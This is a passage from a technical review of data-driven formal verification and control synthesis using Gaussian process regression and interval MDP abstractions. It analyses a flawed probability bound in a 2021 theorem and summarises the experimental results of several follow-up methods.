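The 2021 model has random motion, so its transition theorem must account for the learning error exceeding ε and the noise exceeding a chosen limit η. The upper bound should use the probability that at least one component fails, which is 1 minus the product of the success probabilities. The paper instead multiplies the failure probabilities, which gives the probability that all components fail. If two components each succeed with probability 0.99, the paper's formula gives 0.0001 instead of 0.0199.

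In March 2022, after publication, the group posted a revision that corrects other problems in the theorem. The published upper bound omits the case in which the noise exceeds η, and the revision adds it. The published lower bound has its geometric test backwards, so the bound is positive exactly when the image does not fit inside the shrunken target. The revision reverses the test, but it keeps the wrong complement for the learning error and uses the same form in the new noise term.

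The following table gives the upper bounds for two components when each learning-error and noise event has probability 0.99.

| Version | Image misses the enlarged target | Image touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2021 | 0.0001 | 0.9607 |
| Revised in March 2022 | 0.0002 | 0.9608 |
| Correct complement for both events | 0.0394 | 1 |
| 2025 form (no random motion) | 0.0199 | 1 |

The 2020 paper had the correct complement for the learning error, so the 2021 theorem introduced the mistake. The two expressions agree in one dimension, and the discrepancy grows with the number of components.

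This can affect all the main outputs. If the upper bounds on bad cells are too small, the adversary cannot send enough probability there, and a cell may wrongly enter the "yes" set. The second column of numbers causes the opposite error. In the model, the system leaves X with probability at least 0.039 at each step, even from the middle of the region. A cell two or more steps from its goal then has an upper bound of at most about 0.92, which puts it in the "no" set at the paper's threshold of 0.95. Both errors also affect the near-optimality gap. The strategy will still run on the real system, but its stated guarantee may be wrong.

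How far this changed the published results depends on the values in the group's code. The paper gives 0.99 only as an example for both events. The upper bound should instead be 1 minus the product of all the success probabilities when the image misses the enlarged target, and 1 otherwise. The noise in the linear example never exceeds 0.01, so setting η to 0.01 would remove the noise term there, and a slightly larger ε would make the learning term negligible.

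### What the final probability means

The 0.82 figure for ten steps of the rotation system includes the risk of a bad learned model ten times, but the model does not change during a run. The GP error bound covers all points at once, so if it holds at the first step, it also holds at the tenth. For two components, it holds with probability at least 0.9801. If the system is certain to stay safe whenever the bound holds, it stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.98.

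The lower figure comes from the proof of correctness, which relies on the Markov property, the assumption that the next step depends only on the current state and action. The real system has this property, but uncertainty about the learned model does not, because a model error that affects one step will still be there in the next.

The 0.82 reflects uncertainty about whether the data were misleading. It does not mean that 82 out of 100 runs will succeed, because the rotation system has one action and no random motion. Runs from the same point all follow the same path, so either all of them stay safe or none do.

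Skovbekk and colleagues present their single probability as an advantage. They object that many sampling-based methods give guarantees conditional on a confidence "not rooted in a probability measure on the system". They also criticise methods based on barrier functions for using the GP error as a "confidence wrapper", a separate statement attached to the result. They call their own approach Bayesian, with a well-defined probability measure over the system's trajectories. A single number is convenient because an engineer can compare it directly with the threshold in a PCTL formula.

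The objection also applies to their own method. Because δ is a probability over the noise in the data, it describes confidence in the learned model rather than a property of the system's motion. Converting it into a probability about the dynamics would require the prior that the group chose not to assume.

Other methods keep the two separate. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), the unknown process lies inside the learned IMDP with probability at least 1 − δ, which the method ensures by dividing δ equally among all the transitions. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) starts from the failure probability of each interval and calculates the overall confidence. If each interval fails with probability at most γ, the whole abstraction supports a correct solution with probability at least 1 − γ|S|²|Act|, where |S| and |Act|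 are the numbers of states and actions. For 1,025 states and one action, an overall confidence of 99% requires γ to be about one in a hundred million. The GP method could allow a much larger failure probability for each bound, because one bound covers every cell. With two components and one action, only two regressions have to be right, so δ = 0.005 for each is enough.

Counting the risk at every step is merely conservative if there is one action and δ is fixed in advance, because the first step already accounts for the risk of error in the whole model. With several actions, it can understate the risk, because synthesis chooses an action after seeing the data, and an action may look best because its model is wrong. With four modes and two components, all eight regressions are right with probability of at least 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, which leaves a risk of up to about 0.08, but the count for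 a one-step plan allows for only 0.0199. For a safety requirement, counting the risk at every step is sufficient once the run has at least as many steps as there are actions.

The 2025 rule for ε depends on the posterior mean, so it effectively selects δ after the data arrive, but the theorem requires a δ chosen beforehand.

Overly cautious bounds can also rule out safe regions. The earlier PCTL formula lets the system pass only through regions where the chance of entering an unsafe set in the next step is below 0.01. With δ = 0.01 and two components, the upper bound on that chance is at least 0.0199, so no region could qualify, however safe it was.

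Counting δ at every step gives no useful guarantee of safety without a time limit, because any positive δ eventually drives the guaranteed probability to zero. Skovbekk and colleagues nevertheless report regions from which a system stays in X forever with probability of at least 0.95, probably because δ was so small that the computer rounded 1 − δ to 1. Counting δ only once would support such verdicts without relying on rounding. The engineer would fix δ before collecting data, build the intervals as if the error bound held, and attach to the result a confidence of at least 1 − n|A|δ, where n is the number of components and |A| the number of actions.

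## What the experiments showed and how the method has been extended

The group tested all three versions of the method in simulation, on systems with two or three dimensions. It generated the data from equations that it did not give to the method.

### The 2020 safety tests

Jackson and colleagues verified three linear systems over ten steps, using the safe square and 1,024 cells from the earlier rotation example and 1,000 data points. Each model had cells from which the system was certain to stay safe and cells from which it was certain to leave. For other cells the bounds were 0 and 1, which gives no information.

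They also varied the allowed error ε. As ε shrank, so did the area of guaranteed safety, until the lower bound was zero almost everywhere because the regression could not guarantee such a small error. A large ε is also a problem because it shrinks the target cell on every side. A cell of side 0.25 shrinks to a square of side 0.01 when ε = 0.12, and nothing is left when ε = 0.125.

Another test let the system switch freely between two of the linear systems. Switching can make a safe system unsafe if one action moves the state to a place from which the other takes it out of the square. That did not happen here, and the guarantees held even for 1,000 steps.

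The last test system was nonlinear:

x₁′ = x₁ − 0.05x₂
x₂′ = x₂ + 0.1 sin x₁

The system spirals slowly outwards, and after six steps the method could guarantee safety only near the centre. The grid probably causes much of this loss. The real system moves vertically by at most 0.1 per step, or 0.6 in six steps. If ε was again 0.12, the adversary could move the state a whole cell up or down at every step, or up to 1.5 in six steps.

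### The 2021 strategy tests

For strategy synthesis, Jackson and colleagues used a square from −2 to 2 in both directions, again divided into 1,024 cells, and a threshold of 0.95. The first system had three unknown linear modes, with 200 data points for each. The task was to reach a desired region while avoiding obstacles. The results closely resembled those of an earlier method by Lahijanian that needed the true equations.

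The second system had four nonlinear modes, which pushed it right, left, up or down by 0.3 to 0.7 per step and sideways by up to 0.4. The model included the fact that each step starts from the current position, and the movement was learned from 300 data points per mode. When the task was only to reach one region, many cells were in the "yes" set and many were in the "no" set.

When the task was to visit two destinations and avoid an obstacle, the "no" set contained only the obstacle. The upper bound in the 2021 transition theorem is faulty, and with the paper's example probabilities of 0.99, it would have put many other cells in that set too. The group's code must therefore have used different values or a different formula.

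This was the test in which many cells had the uninformative near-optimality gap of 1. Jackson and colleagues also simulated several runs, two from undecided cells and the others from "yes" cells. All but one completed the task. The other hit the obstacle, and the researchers do not report where it started. A failure from an undecided cell would not contradict the guarantee. A single failure from a "yes" cell would not disprove it either, but should be rare, since the guaranteed probability of success there is at least 0.95.

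### The 2025 verification tests

Skovbekk and colleagues first measured the effect of more data on a linear system that had to reach a goal without entering an obstacle. They compared the transition intervals with those of a model built from the true equations.

| Data points | Run time | Average interval width, relative to known dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 seconds | 48 times |
| 500 | 10.3 seconds | 24 times |
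| 2,000 | 140 seconds | 16 times |

Twenty times as much data made the intervals three times narrower and the run 48 times longer. Even 100 points were enough to place some cells in the "yes" and "no" sets.

On the same system, they compared their method with one that uses barrier functions, here polynomials of degree eight. With 500 data points, their method took 0.82 seconds and the barrier method took 12 seconds. Their method also guaranteed safety from more cells, and after five steps the barrier method could not guarantee it from any.

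This comparison covers only one two-dimensional linear system and one kind of barrier, although researchers also build barriers with neural networks and linear programming. Skovbekk and colleagues computed a new barrier for every starting cell, which accounts for much of the computation time. The guarantees also differ, because the barrier results carry a separate confidence of 95%.

Another test used 200 data points and varied the grid from 17 to 10,001 states. Finer grids narrowed the gap between the lower and upper probabilities, but each refinement helped less than the one before. The best single value of ε was about 0.15, but choosing ε separately for each pair of cells did better on every grid.

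The nonlinear test used 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, and took 38 minutes. Both the "yes" set and the undecided set grew as the group allowed more steps. The undecided set grew because uncertainty accumulates, and cells that the system might re-enter contributed to the growth.

The largest test used a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers by changing its heading, to represent an aircraft with a feedback controller. The aircraft had to avoid an obstacle and reach a destination, and if it entered a geofenced area, it also had to have at least a 95% chance of reaching a second region.

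The group generated 100,000 data points, began with 280 cells and split undecided cells in 12 rounds, which took 35 hours and produced 309,092 cells. The "yes" set grew from 21.4% to 49.3% of the volume and the "no" set from 17.5% to 26.4%, so the undecided share fell from about 61% to 24%. The result also pointed to a weakness in the controller, because the method could not guarantee the required chance of reaching the second region from most of the geofenced area, although some simulated runs did reach it.

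### Where the computing time goes

The time for one regression grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. The time to bound the prediction and its uncertainty over the cells grows with the square of that number.

In the linear test, going from 500 to 2,000 points multiplied the run time by 13.6. Quadratic growth would have multiplied it by 16 and cubic growth by 64, so bounding the cells probably took longer than the regression. Skovbekk and colleagues report that bounding the cells took most of the 38 minutes in the nonlinear test.

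The number of cells is a harder problem. The nonlinear test had 128 cells along each axis. The same resolution would need about 2.1 million cells in three dimensions and 268 million in four. An ordinary IMDP can have an interval for every pair of cells under every action. For one action, that is up to 268 million intervals in two dimensions and 4.4 trillion in three. Splitting only the undecided cells, as in the aircraft test, postpones the problem but does not remove it. The problem exists even when the equations are known, and Skovbekk and colleagues conclude that learning does not make verification fundamentally harder.

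### Local regressions and data from the run itself

Regression takes less computation if it uses only nearby data. In the aircraft test, each cell had its own regression on the nearest 1,000 points, so a single error bound no longer covered the whole region. With 309,092 cells and three components, there are about 927,000 regressions, and an overall confidence of 99% requires a failure probability δ of about one in a hundred million for each. The error bound hardly depends on δ, so making δ this small loosens it only slightly.

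Local regression is also fast enough to use while the system is running. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Synergistic Offline-Online Control Synthesis via Local Gaussian Process Regression*, first compute a strategy in advance, as before. At each step of the run, the controller then

1. fits a regression to the 75 data points nearest the current state,
2. predicts the next state from the exact current position, not from the whole cell,
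3. chooses the action with the best worst-case value, using the probabilities computed in advance, and
4. adds the observed transition to the data and narrows the intervals of nearby cells.

The second step removes the error due to cell size for the next move. But often every action has a worst-case value of zero. The controller then chooses actions with a higher upper bound, a lower risk of violating the task, or a shorter expected distance to completion.

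The group tested the online controller on a four-action system with 200 initial data points per action. It chose three starting states for which the strategy computed in advance gave no guarantee, and ran 500 simulations. The online controller reduced violations in all cases, and in some cases success rose from 0% to 100%. Some runs neither succeeded nor failed within the 500-step limit. From one starting state, updating the data led to more violations than leaving the regressions fixed. With a single global regression and online updates, every trial timed out after 24 hours.

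These gains are empirical, since the guaranteed probability at the chosen starts was zero. The intervals never widen during a run, because the method replaces one only when the new one is narrower. But the claim that the guarantees can only improve needs care, because each new regression has its own chance of being wrong, and those chances add up when the method keeps the narrowest of many intervals.

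Exploring from a state with no guarantee could damage a real robot, so another group's book chapter, *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, makes safe exploration part of the problem. Its algorithm searches the finite model for loops that the robot can follow indefinitely without violating its task. It picks the loop that should reduce the uncertainty most, collects data there, rebuilds the model and repeats. It stops when it finds a strategy that meets the required probability or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

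The chapter also differs in keeping the confidence in the learning error bound separate from the transition intervals, which avoids counting the same learning risk at every step. The intervals assume that the bound holds and include only the effects of the noise, the cell size and the remaining error. To save time, the chapter uses sparse GPs, which replace the full dataset with a small set of representative points. Jackson and colleagues chose local regressions instead, partly because sparse approximations can lack analytical guarantees.

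### Deep kernels

The squared exponential kernel relates points only by their distance, so it needs a lot of data in higher dimensions. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, first pass each state through a neural network g and then apply the kernel to the outputs:

κ_deep(x, x′) = κ(g(x), g(x′))

The network can learn, for example, that distant states behave alike because the dynamics oscillate. It trains on the full dataset, while the regression uses only a few hundred points.

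On a Dubins car with seven actions, the first abstraction took 434 minutes with the best deep kernel and 4,876 minutes with an ordinary GP. Bounding the kernel over the cells took 9 of those minutes with the deep kernel and 4,866 with the ordinary GP. After two refinements, the deep kernel left 13% of the volume undecided and the ordinary GP left 20%. The deep kernel also worked on a five-dimensional car model that the ordinary GP could not handle, with 44% of the volume in the "yes" set and 39% undecided.

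The networks had more data than the ordinary GP (10,000 points per action against 400 in the three-dimensional test), but this explains only part of their advantage. When Reed and colleagues trained the network on the same 400 points, its largest prediction error was still 0.17, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary GP.

However, Reed and colleagues replace the norm bound B with two assumptions that the main papers avoid, that the dynamics are a random draw from the GP and that the noise is Gaussian. A badly trained network makes the first assumption unreliable. In one mode of a two-dimensional system, the true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction only 21% of the time, when it should have been about 95%. Adding a network layer or changing the training settings fixed this, but the group could detect the problem only because it knew the true dynamics.

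A second difficulty is that the method averages over the uncertainty in the dynamics separately at each step, as if the model error were fresh noise. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that the next step from a cell reaches the goal and a 50% chance that it returns to the same cell. With fresh noise, the system would almost certainly reach the goal eventually. But if the uncertainty is about the dynamics, the real system may return to the cell every time, so the probability of ever reaching the goal stays at about 50%. The correctness theorem of Reed and colleagues does not account for this, so the lower bounds for long runs can be too high. In their tests, all 1,000 simulated runs from each of several "yes" cells succeeded, but those tests could not rule out the problem elsewhere.

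### Storing probabilities by axis

In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) reduce the memory that the finite model needs. If the randomness is independent across dimensions, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per dimension. The model can then store intervals for the rows and columns of the grid instead of for every cell. A grid of four by five cells needs 9 intervals for each state and action instead of 20, and the saving grows with the number of dimensions.

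The guarantees also improve, because the adversary has a smaller set of transition probabilities to choose from. In the earlier rotation example with δ = 0.01, the adversary in an ordinary IMDP could assign zero probability to the six plausible cells. With separate intervals for each axis, it would have to assign them nearly half of the probability.

On one benchmark, a Dubins car learned with a deep kernel, the new model needed 352 MB of memory, compared with 14,266 MB for the ordinary IMDP. The average guaranteed probability of completing the task within ten steps rose from 0.216 to 0.362. Mathiesen and colleagues also verified a six-dimensional and a seven-dimensional system, with average guarantees above 0.95. For the seven-dimensional system, they estimate that the ordinary intervals would take up about 70 terabytes, compared with 2.3 gigabytes for theirs. Both systems were linear and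 their equations were known, so these results can't be used to estimate how much data a GP would need in seven dimensions.

### Unknown noise

The 2021 method learns the dynamics but requires the noise distribution to be known. In *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024), Gracia, Boskos and colleagues solve the reverse problem, in which the equations are known but the noise distribution is not. The noise must be bounded but can enter the equations nonlinearly, as when a gust of wind changes the drag on a pendulum.

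Their method considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the distribution of the observed noise samples. This distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary picks the worst distribution in this set. They choose the set's radius so that it contains the true distribution with a given confidence. Because one set covers the whole model, this confidence does not fall as the number of cells grows. They report it separately from the probability of success.

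For the pendulum, the average gap between the lower and upper probabilities fell from 0.744 with 10,000 noise samples to 0.076 with 100,000, and to zero at the reported precision with a million. Grouping similar samples reduced the 10,000 samples to 43 representatives, and the abstraction then took about five minutes. Without grouping, it exceeded the eight-hour limit. For a three-dimensional vehicle, the average gap was still about 0.45 even with 500 million samples, probably because of the coarse grid of 64,000 cells.
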